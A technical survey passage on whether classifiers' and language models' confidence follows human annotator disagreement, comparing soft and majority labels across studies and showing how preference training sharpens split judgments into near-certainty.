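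Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawn labels and soft labels have the same expected loss for any number of labels. Their proof also shows that each training step changes a label's raw score in proportion to t − q, where t is the training target for that label and q is the model's probability for it. If 70% of annotators chose the label and q is 0.7, a soft label leaves the score unchanged, while a majority label always raises it by 0.3 units. A drawn label raises it by 0.3 units in 70% of steps and lowers it by 0.7 in the other 30%, so the average change is zero.

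The majority label's target of 1 assumes that each item has enough annotators to identify the more popular answer reliably. In a large group of similar items, each with a true 70-30 split in favor of answer A, five annotators per item will make A the majority label on only 84% of the items. If a model gives all these items the same prediction, its loss is lowest when it assigns A a probability of 0.84.

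| Votes per item | Lowest loss with soft labels | Lowest loss with majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 10, with ties broken at random | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 51 | 0.70 | Above 0.99 |

If people split 60-40 on a set of similar items and each item gets five votes, the more popular label will win on about 68% of them. Majority labels from small groups therefore exaggerate how much people agree, but they still give more contested items a lower average target. Some of this effect remains even with a hundred votes per item, because two nearly identical items can split 52-48 and 48-52 and get opposite labels. A model that cannot distinguish them does best by predicting a probability near 0.5. This helps explain why classifiers trained on majority labels are still less confident on items where people disagree.

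### One vote per item can also cause overconfidence

The result for drawn labels holds on average over many draws, but most datasets contain only one label per item and reuse it in every pass through the data. For example, a dataset might contain ten nearly identical photographs of an animal that 70% of people would call a cat, with seven labelled cat and three labelled dog. A small network that cannot tell the photographs apart does best by giving cat a probability of 70% on all ten, for an average loss of 0.61. A large network can memorise each photograph and give nearly 100% to its recorded label, which brings the loss close to 0. It may then confidently predict cat or dog for a new photograph of the same animal, depending on which training photographs the new one most resembles.

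More data or earlier stopping can reduce this kind of overconfidence, because the average of the drawn labels is still correct. Neither can correct the target when a model is trained on well-established majority labels.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments on CIFAR-10H give some idea of the size of the effect. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 of the images for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the other 2,000. When they drew a new vote as each image's label at every epoch, the log loss against the votes on the test images was 0.503. It rose to 0.546 when they kept each drawn label for 5 epochs, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50.

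Keeping a label for 50 epochs also means the network sees only four votes per image. That probably explains part of the increase, but soft labels made from five votes gave a log loss of 0.586. We would expect the remaining difference if the network memorised each image's current label. Training on an ordinary dataset, where each image's label never changes, would probably give even worse results.

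### Changing the target on the same items

Barsoum and colleagues trained face classifiers on label distributions in 2016, but the best-known test of the idea is the later CIFAR-10H study. In it, Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each with a single label. They then fine-tuned each network on 9,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the remaining 1,000, repeating this until every image had been in a test set. The table shows the log loss against the human votes for four of the networks.

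| Training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned on single labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned on the average human distribution for each category | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned on each image's own label distribution | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned on a newly drawn vote at each epoch | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

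Soft labels brought all four networks much closer to people than single labels did, and newly drawn votes worked equally well, as the derivation predicts. But training on category averages was enough to achieve between half and three-quarters of the gain over single labels. These averages give every cat photograph the same target, whether it is clear or blurred, so this part of the gain required no information about which images divide people. Networks that are less certain overall avoid the very confident mistakes that dominate log loss.

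A newer comparison by Singh and colleagues covers text and images. They trained small networks once with soft labels and once with majority labels. Their politeness dataset, POPQUORN, has about seven votes per text, and their image dataset, CIFAR-10H-Hard, contains 1,103 images they selected.

| Dataset | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
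|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but these figures give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The reductions were consistent across ten random seeds, and accuracy changed significantly only on ChaosNLI, where it improved. The researchers chose the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs separately for each target, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

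Soft labels also brought the models' ordering of items by uncertainty closer to the human ordering. The correlation between model and human entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, from 0.35 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10H-Hard, and by 24% on POPQUORN. It rose from 0.29 to 0.39 in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments and from 0.49 to 0.65 for Kohli's DeBERTa classifiers. Across these results, the correlation with majority labels was between just under half and about four-fifths of the correlation with soft labels.

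The quality of a classifier can matter more than the type of label it is trained on. On ChaosNLI items, Kohli's classifier, trained only on majority labels, did better than Singh and colleagues' weaker classifier, which was trained on soft labels.

### Better labels or softer labels?

Collecting more votes can also correct the majority label, so a gain from soft labels may come from fewer wrong labels in the training data. The CIFAR-10H study is open to this objection because its single-label networks were trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels rather than majority labels from the new votes.

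*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects using about 5,500 images of handwritten-style digits. Some came from MNIST, a standard collection, and the rest from Ambiguous-MNIST, whose images blend two digits. For each image, an average of six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The majority label from these answers differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the ambiguous ones.

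The original labels for Ambiguous-MNIST are probabilities from an existing digit classifier, so the study also compares soft labels from people with those from a model. The next table shows the KL divergence between the human distribution and the predictions of LeNet, a small image network, on test images where annotators disagreed.

| Training target | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels (single labels for MNIST, model-made soft labels for Ambiguous-MNIST) | 2.214 | 1.612 |
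| New majority labels from people | 1.661 | 0.905 |
| Soft labels from people | 0.669 | 0.479 |

Correcting the majority label helped, but keeping the whole distribution brought a further large improvement. On images where annotators were unanimous, majority labels and human soft labels gave almost the same divergence, as expected, because the two targets differ only where people disagree.

The objection is stronger for accuracy. On unanimous images from Ambiguous-MNIST, LeNet's accuracy rose 14.8 percentage points with the corrected majority labels and another 4.0 with soft labels. On contested images, each change added 4.4 points. If an experiment made both changes at once, the gains would seem to come from soft labels alone, when they came partly from relabelling.

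Soft labels from the digit classifier did worse than single labels from people. On contested images, the network trained on these soft labels matched the classifier's top answer 88% of the time but people's top answer only 56% of the time. The classifier and the annotators often preferred different digits, so this result reflects wrong answers as well as wrong amounts of uncertainty. A model whose top answers agreed with people's might provide much better soft labels.

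### Complications for soft labels

A soft label based on a few votes can be far from the population's shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh reduced the number of votes per image to 5, 10, 25 or 50 and compared soft labels with three ways of presenting those votes one at a time. Soft labels had the higher log loss in all 12 comparisons. With five votes, the loss was 0.586 with soft labels and 0.560 with one randomly drawn vote per image at each epoch.

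This is weak evidence against soft labels. None of the 12 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and soft labels did better with 25 votes (0.539) than with 50 (0.563), which suggests that chance differences between runs were large. Even with five votes, soft labels did far better than majority labels did with the same kind of network in the main experiment (0.728).

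*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) concludes from theory that methods using every label can learn faster and make good calibration easier, but only if they represent the labelling process correctly or can learn it. Methods using combined labels learn more slowly but are more robust. Keeping every vote may therefore not help if, for instance, the model wrongly assumes that all annotators are equally reliable.

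Information about agreement is also less useful for some goals. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) wanted classifiers to avoid mistakes on clear cases, such as comments that nearly everyone considers toxic. They tried giving high-agreement items more weight in training, showing them more often, discarding contested items and predicting the size of the vote margin. None of these methods helped consistently. Classifiers trained the ordinary way already made most of their mistakes on contested items. On a large set of online comments, one classifier's error rate was 5.3%, but 1.8% when each error counted in proportion to annotators' agreement. These tests scored the classifiers' decisions rather than their probabilities, so they don't contradict the evidence that soft labels bring probabilities closer to the human shares.

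### Was there a match to lose?

When developers fine-tune a pretrained network for a labelling task, they usually add a new final layer, called a classification head, with random starting weights. Even if the layers below it have learned helpful features, the head's first probabilities are not useful for predicting which label is right or which items divide people, so any match with human agreement has to form during training.

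Training on single labels can improve the match between a model's confidence and human agreement. When Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 9,000 more images with single labels, log loss against the human votes fell from 0.82 to 0.57 for a ResNet and from 0.71 to 0.54 for VGG. They expected some improvement from the additional data. Training on soft labels produced a much closer match.

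A match could also form early in training and then fade. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, found this pattern by recording a network's predictions for each item throughout training. They used artificial three-class data in which they knew each label's true probability, and gave each item one label.

Predictions on easy items moved straight to the recorded label. When an item's label was far from the true distribution, predictions first approached that distribution and later moved towards the label. Most predictions were close to the true probabilities when early stopping would have ended training. By the end, the network had nearly memorised its labels.

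The explanation lies in how training on one item changes predictions for others. In simplified form, a step on item u changes the prediction for item o by

change in q(o) ≈ learning rate × similarity(o, u) × [target(u) − q(u)]

Early in training, the predictions for items similar to item o are far from their targets, so those items have a strong combined influence on o's prediction. If their labels are random draws, the average label is close to o's true distribution. As the network fits the similar items, the gap between their predictions and targets shrinks, and their influence fades. Item o's own label then dominates and pulls the predicted probability of that label towards 100%.

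This is good evidence that a match can be lost when a network memorises single labels, but it applies less directly to majority labels. If similar items all have a 70-30 split and many votes, nearly all of them will have the same majority label. Training on these labels then pushes the predicted probability of that label towards 100% from the start. The probability might still pass through 70% as it rises, but nothing would keep it there.

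Ren and colleagues report the same turning pattern for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, although the path for a difficult image was so erratic that they had to average successive predictions to see the pattern. Each image had only one label, so the experiment could not show whether the predictions had approached the share of people who chose each label. The paths also come from training images, and a network may behave differently on new ones.

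Singh and colleagues found that validation loss levelled off or began to rise earlier for majority-label classifiers than for soft-label classifiers, which could train for more epochs without overfitting. But each classifier's loss was measured against its own type of label. The rising loss of a majority-label classifier therefore shows that its predictions were getting worse at matching majority labels, but doesn't show that they had previously been close to the human distribution.

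Late in training in the digit experiments, majority labels had narrowed the differences in confidence between images but preserved much of their order. With majority labels, LeNet gave the recorded label an average probability of 0.99 on MNIST training images with unanimous votes and 0.96 on those with split votes. With human soft labels, the averages were 0.96 and 0.79. Pavlovic and colleagues also correlated these probabilities with the share of annotators who had been unsure about each image, and found correlations of −0.47 with majority labels and −0.70 with soft labels. Soft labels did better partly because the network had trained on the votes for those same images.

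### Why do the face networks match people better?

Singh and Pakrashi found that networks correlated more strongly with people on FER+, where the training labels were majority votes, than on CIFAR-10H, where they were CIFAR-10's original labels. If majority labels were especially harmful compared with other single labels, the correlations should have been lower on FER+.

The derivation does not predict that CIFAR-10 should do better. CIFAR-10 labels would have a target of 0.7 on a 70-30 image only if each came from a randomly chosen annotator, but Peterson and colleagues say that the recorded category in standard image datasets usually comes from a human consensus or from the dataset's creators. FER+ majority labels come from at most ten votes, so for a group of similar faces with a 70-30 split, they would produce a target of about 0.90, which still carries some information about disagreement.

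The comparison also changes more than the labels. FER+ has a wider range of disagreement, and people disagree about its faces for different reasons. The task is also harder, with the two MobileNetV3 networks 93% and 95% accurate on CIFAR-10H but only 78% and 79% on FER+. Confidence tends to vary more on harder tasks, which could raise the correlation whatever the source of the labels.

A fair test would train the same network on the same faces three times, once with one randomly drawn vote per face, once with the majority label and once with the full label distribution. Inoshita and Ueno's FER+ experiments come close to this for the last two. The aleatoric uncertainty of their five networks trained on majority labels followed human disagreement almost as closely as the uncertainty of their one classifier trained on label distributions. Using five networks probably improved the majority-label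 result, but the small difference suggests that majority labels on FER+ preserve much of the information about which faces people disagree on.

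## Does a language model's confidence follow human agreement?

A classifier learns a task from labelled items, but a large language model can label an item from written instructions or a few examples in its prompt, so its confidence need not come from any dataset's majority labels. That confidence follows human agreement only in part, and the result depends on how researchers measure it. Larger base models' token probabilities are closer than smaller ones' to the share of people who chose each label, but a second group of people matches those shares much more closely. Models' stated confidence fell on contested items in one 2026 study but not in another.

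### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) is an early test on ChaosNLI. It had nine language models choose a label for each item and estimated the probability of each label in two ways. The first method took the five most likely next tokens, added up the probabilities of those that stood for each label, and rescaled the totals to add up to one. The second sampled many answers to the same question and counted the labels. The main results use 500 samples per item, enough to keep the average error on a 50-50 split below 0.02.

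The table shows how far five of the models were from the human votes, measured by average Jensen-Shannon distance on 100 random items from each part of ChaosNLI. In the sampling tests, the model replied with either an option's number or its name.

| Model | Token probability | Sampling, numbered options | Sampling, named options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | 0.258 | 0.263 | 0.232 |
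| OPT-IML-Max (30 billion) | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| GPT-3, text-davinci-002 (175 billion) | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.315 |
| GPT-3, text-davinci-003 (175 billion) | 0.330 | 0.334 | 0.344 |
| StableVicuna (13 billion) | 0.328 | 0.504 | 0.502 |

In Nie and colleagues' 2020 figures, the average distance from the votes over the same three parts was about 0.33 for equal probabilities and 0.06 for a second panel of people. The comparison is approximate because the items differ, but it suggests that text-davinci-003 was no closer to the votes than equal probabilities would have been, even though it chose the right label on about two-thirds of the items. StableVicuna's distance, measured from its token probabilities, was almost the same, but its accuracy was only 46%. The distance alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is too sure of mostly correct answers or can barely do the task.

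If researchers sample one-token answers without altering the model's probabilities, the two readings should differ only by chance. They were close for most of the models, but StableVicuna's distance rose from 0.33 to 0.50. StableVicuna had no training on inference tasks, so it may often have given answers that weren't valid options. The sampling formula counts these answers in the total but not toward any label.

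Larger models did not always come closer to the human votes. The two GPT-3 models were by far the largest, yet Flan-T5-XXL and OPT-IML-Max did better. However, the instruction tuning of those two smaller models had included some inference tasks, so the models differed in relevant training as well as size. On the αNLI and SNLI parts, none of the language models came closer to the votes than a fine-tuned RoBERTa, even with that training.

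Lee and colleagues also report that on items with high human disagreement, the models were less accurate and their probabilities were further from the human votes. The greater distance is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because some drop is unavoidable when votes are closely split. An even spread of probability would be close to the votes on these items, so the models must have put too much probability on one label or picked labels that few people chose.

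### Size and pretraining

*Lost in Inference* compares models within the same family, which removes much of the difference in training. The researchers tested six base models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. Each prompt listed the possible answers as lettered options, and the researchers turned the probabilities of the letters into a predicted distribution. On most tasks, the models needed at least one worked example in the prompt to reach reasonable accuracy.

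On ChaosNLI, the larger models had a lower JSD from the human votes than the smaller ones. The researchers also trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, and JSD fell as training went on. Both results differ from those of 2020, when Nie and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a classifier and its closeness to the votes. The distances were also lower than the 2020 classifiers' and better than chance, but still substantially higher than the distance between two groups of people. (The paper's abstract calls this last gap a higher "similarity", but the results describe a higher distance.)

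Some of the match therefore develops while a model is only learning to predict text, before anyone trains it on majority labels or human preferences. But a falling JSD doesn't prove that larger models are better at recognising contested items. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on every item, and a model always gives its top label a probability of 90%. The total variation distance is 0.10 when the model's top label is the majority label and 0.70 when it is the minority label. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the average distance falls from 0.34 to 0.22, even though the model's confidence stays at 90% on every item.

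In the study, accuracy was higher on items where the human votes had low entropy, and where people disagreed, the models more often chose one of the less popular labels. The researchers also read 40 of the MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong and found some ambiguity in all of them. On one, 31 of 100 annotators had chosen the same "wrong" label as the model. These results show that the model's errors fall largely on items that people find contestable, but not whether its confidence was lower on those items.

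### Generations as participants

In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) treated each generation as a participant in an annotation study, whereas researchers usually sample repeated answers to estimate one model's probabilities. They gave the models the exact instructions that human annotators had received for an inference task, and asked for explanations as well as labels. They varied the participants by changing the generation settings, using different sizes of model from one family, or pooling answers from unrelated models.

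Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they had their own patterns of judgment and disagreement. Their explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can't simply replace human annotators where the diversity of judgments matters.

The pooled result also doesn't show whether an individual model's confidence follows human agreement, because a pool can resemble a divided crowd even when no model in it is less confident on divisive items. For example, if three models each give a different label with complete certainty, the pool has the maximum entropy for three labels, but each model's own predicted distribution has an entropy of zero.

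### Stated confidence and politeness ratings

Two 2026 studies compared models' stated confidence with human disagreement and reached opposite results. Both measured a model's confidence in its own answer rather than its prediction of how people would vote.

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested models on 18 labelling tasks, one of which came with individual annotators' scores. In that task, the models sorted 498 written requests into three classes of politeness. Five people had rated each request from 1 to 25, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the five ratings.

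Five of the six models tested were ordinary language models, which wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 beside each answer. The sixth, Jev, is a commercial "decision model" from TypeSafe. It returns a choice, a probability for every label and a confidence score instead of text.

If confidence followed agreement, it would be lower where the ratings were more spread out, so the correlation between confidence and spread would be negative. All six rank correlations were slightly positive, from 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. Only those for Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.095) were statistically significant.

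Opus 5 was also the best calibrated to correctness of the models in the study, with a median ECE of 0.066 across the 15 main tasks. Evidently, a model can be well calibrated to a single correct label without being less confident where people disagree.

### Stated confidence and split scoring decisions

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) used conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot on the learning platform Khan Academy. Three experts judged whether each conversation met a criterion, such as showing that the student understood a particular concept. They were unanimous on 90% of the 2,100 yes-or-no decisions and split 2 to 1 on the rest.

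Three small language models made the same decisions. After each decision, they answered the question "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" The table shows their average confidence on unanimous and split decisions. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the confidence values. The last column is the rank correlation between confidence and the time the experts took.

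| Model | Distinct confidence values | Unanimous | Split | Effect size | Correlation with experts' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 1.16 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36 | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

All three models were less confident on split decisions. They were also less confident on decisions that took the experts longer, after adjusting for each expert's usual speed. Time is a useful second measure because it can separate easy decisions from hard ones even when all three experts agreed.

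An effect size can make a small change look large. Gemini's average confidence fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but its confidence varied so little overall that this was half a standard deviation. Converting the effect sizes into correlations makes them easier to compare with the politeness results. If a share p of the decisions are split,

r = d / √(d² + 1 / (p(1 − p)))

With p at about 0.10, the correlations between confidence and a split vote are roughly −0.33 for Claude, −0.20 for GPT and −0.16 for Gemini. Confidence does follow human agreement, but only modestly, and no more closely than it does for ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10H.

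Three votes are also a noisy measure of disagreement. If each expert made a random mistake on 3.5% of decisions, about 10% of decisions would be split without any real difference of opinion. But random mistakes would be unrelated to a model's confidence, so the results suggest that many of the splits marked harder decisions. If some splits were caused by mistakes, the true relationship is stronger than the measured correlations.

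Burleigh notes that the correlation doesn't show what the models respond to. A long conversation could lower a model's confidence and also take experts longer to read, even if the model didn't recognize why the case was borderline. The study also covers only criteria on which experts agreed well overall, so the result may not hold where disagreement is more common.

### Why the two results may differ

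The most likely explanation is that human disagreement coincided with model errors in one task but not in the other. Gemini's confidence was close to 1 on nearly every scoring decision, so its ECE nearly equals the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. Its ECE was 0.066 on unanimous decisions and 0.374 on split ones, which implies that it matched the majority label on about 93% of the first and 61% of the second. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because another three experts might have reversed a 2-to-1 vote.

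On the politeness task, accuracy was almost unrelated to the spread of ratings, with a correlation of −0.01 for Jev and −0.03 for Opus 5. A model that correctly estimated its chance of being right would therefore be less confident on split scoring decisions, but not on requests with widely spread ratings. Jev's results fit this account, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones but showed no sign of following human disagreement. It was right on about 61% of all requests, but on 90% of those where its confidence was at least 0.9, which made up a fifth of the total.

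The type of disagreement probably contributes. A scoring criterion comes with notes and examples that define what counts, so experts mostly disagree about whether borderline evidence is enough. Politeness depends more on each person's own standards, so two people can disagree about how polite a request is without either finding the question hard.

Disagreement measured by the standard deviation of ratings can also differ sharply from disagreement in labels. Suppose five people rate one request 15, 17, 20, 23 and 25, and another 12, 13, 13, 14 and 14. The standard deviations are 3.7 and 0.7, so the first request looks far more contested. But if every score of 14 or more counts as polite, all five people agree on the first request and split 3 to 2 on the second. A model that was less confident on the second request would be following the split in labels, but this would weaken the correlation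 between its uncertainty and the standard deviation of ratings. Converting each annotator's rating to a label before measuring disagreement would test how much this matters.

Bunched confidence values are a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two studies. Across Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, the ordinary language models mostly gave a few round numbers between 0.7 and 0.95, which leaves little room to distinguish one item from another. But Jev used the full range and still had a correlation of 0.07 in the wrong direction. In the scoring study, Gemini used only three values and was still less confident on split decisions, while GPT-5.4 nano used 36 and had a weaker result than Claude, which used 13.

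Noise in the human ratings can't explain the result either. A standard deviation computed from five ratings is a rough estimate, and that noise pulls any correlation towards zero. But if it halved a true correlation of −0.30, the expected correlation would still be about −0.15, and with 498 items a positive value would very rarely occur by chance. The study would probably have detected a strong match between confidence and human agreement, though it could have missed a weak one.

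### What does stated confidence agree with?

The meaning of a stated confidence of 90% is unclear when an item is contested. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) scored the same stated confidences against four possible meanings. Seven language models each labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times under each of 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model gave both labels together or separately, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

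For the six versions that included confidence, the researchers computed ECE four times, changing what counted as a correct answer.

| What the model's label had to match | ECE, offensive language | ECE, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's label in another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The same model's label under another version of the task | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| The majority label from people | 0.160 | 0.111 |
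| The label from one randomly chosen person | 0.218 | 0.163 |

The error was roughly three to four times as large when measured against one person as when measured against the same model under another version of the task. Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence tracks its own repeated outputs more closely than it tracks agreement with people.

The table supports that conclusion for the level of confidence. If 70% of people give the most common label, a model that always chooses that label will match a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time. High stated confidence is therefore further from the model's rate of agreement with individual people than from its rate of agreement with the majority. Baan and colleagues' oracle, which copies the human votes, would show the opposite pattern.

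However, a low ECE doesn't prove that a model's confidence refers to a particular target. Llama 4's average confidence on offensive language was 88%, and its ECE against another run was 0.11. It repeated its label about 99% of the time, judging by these figures, so the error came from underconfidence. Changing the task lowered the model's agreement with itself, which brought that agreement closer to its stated confidence. The lowest error in the table may therefore come from average confidence and average agreement happening to be similar.

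The study also tested how confidence ranked the tweets, but only against the stability of the models' own labels. For each tweet, the researchers checked whether a model's label changed between versions of the task. They then measured the probability that a tweet with a changed label had lower confidence than one with a stable label, where 0.5 is chance. This probability ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across models and tasks, so low confidence was a useful sign of an unstable label. Calibration error cannot show whether confidence was also lower on the tweets that divided people, but the dataset has about 15 human ratings per tweet, so a direct comparison is possible.

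The models' stated confidence also changed with the number of tweets shown at once, even though the human votes stayed the same. Average confidence in the offensive-language label was 6.6 percentage points lower when models saw six tweets at once, and it fell for all seven models. If a model's confidence equalled the agreement rate with one layout, it would not equal it with the other.

Asking for confidence can also change the labels. It raised the share of tweets that models labeled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share they labeled hate speech by 1.0 point. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, asking for confidence changed accuracy by a median of only 0.2 points, but one model's accuracy on one task changed by 11.4 points.

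### Stated and token-based confidence often disagree

If a model's stated confidence reported its token probabilities, a result for one would also apply to the other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, using 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared that rating with the probability of the chosen option's token.

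Across individual items, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability averaged only 0.135. The correlation between their averages over all the items in a test was much higher, at 0.48. Models and tasks with high token probabilities thus tended to have high stated confidence too, but stated confidence was a poor guide to which items had the higher token probability. Choosing items for human review depends on those differences between items.

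The study also compares base models with instruction-tuned ones.

| Average result | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and token-based confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Instruction-tuned models stated higher confidence, and their stated confidence was further from both their token probabilities and their accuracy. Their token probabilities were often close to 1, which leaves little variation for stated confidence to correlate with. The correlation was stronger in larger base models than in smaller ones, while in instruction-tuned models it stayed flat or fell with size.

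These comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training, because the prompts differed too. Base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while instruction-tuned models received only a description of the format. Zhang and colleagues found that when both examples had the same score, models tended to repeat a narrow range of values, and the correlation weakened. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence but made it follow token probability less closely.

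The study didn't compare either kind of confidence with human label distributions on any of its eight tasks, so it can't show which is closer to human agreement. Although the two kinds correlate with each other at only 0.135, both could still correlate with human agreement at up to about 0.75 if they captured different parts of it. But a good result for one is little evidence about the other. For instance, the lower JSD of larger base models on ChaosNLI comes entirely from token probabilities, so a developer whose provider returns only text would have to test the model's stated confidence separately.

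## Does preference training destroy the match?

Preference training can destroy the match in level. In theory, it turns a 60-40 split among people into near-certainty, and in experiments, a closely related kind of training has moved models' answers further from people's. The evidence doesn't show that it destroys the match in order. Instruction tuning, which comes before preference training, causes part of the damage, and some training recipes cause very little.

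### How a 60-40 split becomes 99 to 1

In preference training, a reward model learns a score r for every answer from people's choices between pairs. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, but pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Training maximises

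average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π₀ is the starting model's and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π for this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this distribution π*. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal.

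Suppose the starting model gives A 60% and B 40%, the same split as the people who compared them. Its odds in favour of A are 1.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58, which gives 98.9% for A and 1.1% for B. With β = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.5, which gives 69% and 31%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

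Even the result for β = 1 is too high, because the human split counts twice, once in the starting model and once in the reward. A model that started at 50-50 would have ended at exactly 60-40.

The table repeats the calculation for other splits. In each row, the starting model matches the human split perfectly, and the reward model has learned the same split.

| People's split | Confidence at β = 1 | Confidence at β = 0.1 | Chance that ten samples at β = 0.1 all give the majority label |
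|---|---|---|---|
| 55-45 | 59.9% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 60-40 | 69.2% | 98.9% | 89% |
| 70-30 | 84.5% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 90-10 | 98.8% | Above 99.99% | Above 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, training makes the model's confidence far too high but keeps the items in the same order. With two labels, it multiplies the log odds on every item by 1 + 1/β, which is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = β / (1 + β), or 0.09 here. Someone with exact token probabilities could still rank the items by human agreement, but someone who draws ten answers per item would see the same label ten times on most items and could hardly tell a 70-30 item from a 90-10 one.

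The order also depends on an accurate reward model. At β = 0.1, an error in the reward gap shifts the trained model's log odds ten times as far as an equal error in the starting model's log odds. Suppose the reward model learns a gap of 0.7 for the 60-40 item and 0.6 for the 70-30 item, when the true gaps are 0.405 and 0.847. The trained model's confidence is then 99.94% on the first and 99.89% on the second, so training has reversed the order that the starting model had right.

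Removing the penalty makes the problem worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51-49 preference, where a model that only maximises reward will always give the answer that 51% prefer. They also show that the bias remains when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better preference data alone would not remove it.

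DPO, which skips the reward model, has the same optimum. But its training data often contain only one vote for each pair of answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a single vote, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, just as the loss for a majority label keeps falling until its probability reaches 100%. If 60% of the votes on a pair favoured A and 40% favoured B, the opposing votes would keep the optimal gap finite.

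These results describe the endpoint of training run to completion, but developers usually stop earlier. They also assume that people compared the same answers that are being measured. Preference data mostly consist of longer responses to ordinary requests, so an effect on a labelling task has to carry over from training on those responses.

Some sharpening is also intended. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and note that much of it may be random error. If so, favouring the majority cancels out individual mistakes. That helps when people disagree about a sum, but the formula does the same when they disagree about a sentence with two reasonable readings, where it does harm.

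Reinforcement learning may also sharpen predictions in another way. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyses how a training step on one text changes predictions for another. Language models represent different texts by internal vectors that often point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Because of this similarity, part of each update also raises the probability of a rewarded token in other texts. The model samples its own training answers, so it is mostly rewarded for tokens it already favours. This effect doesn't depend on most annotators preferring the same answer, so it could raise confidence even on items where people split evenly.

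### Which rewards preserve the human shares?

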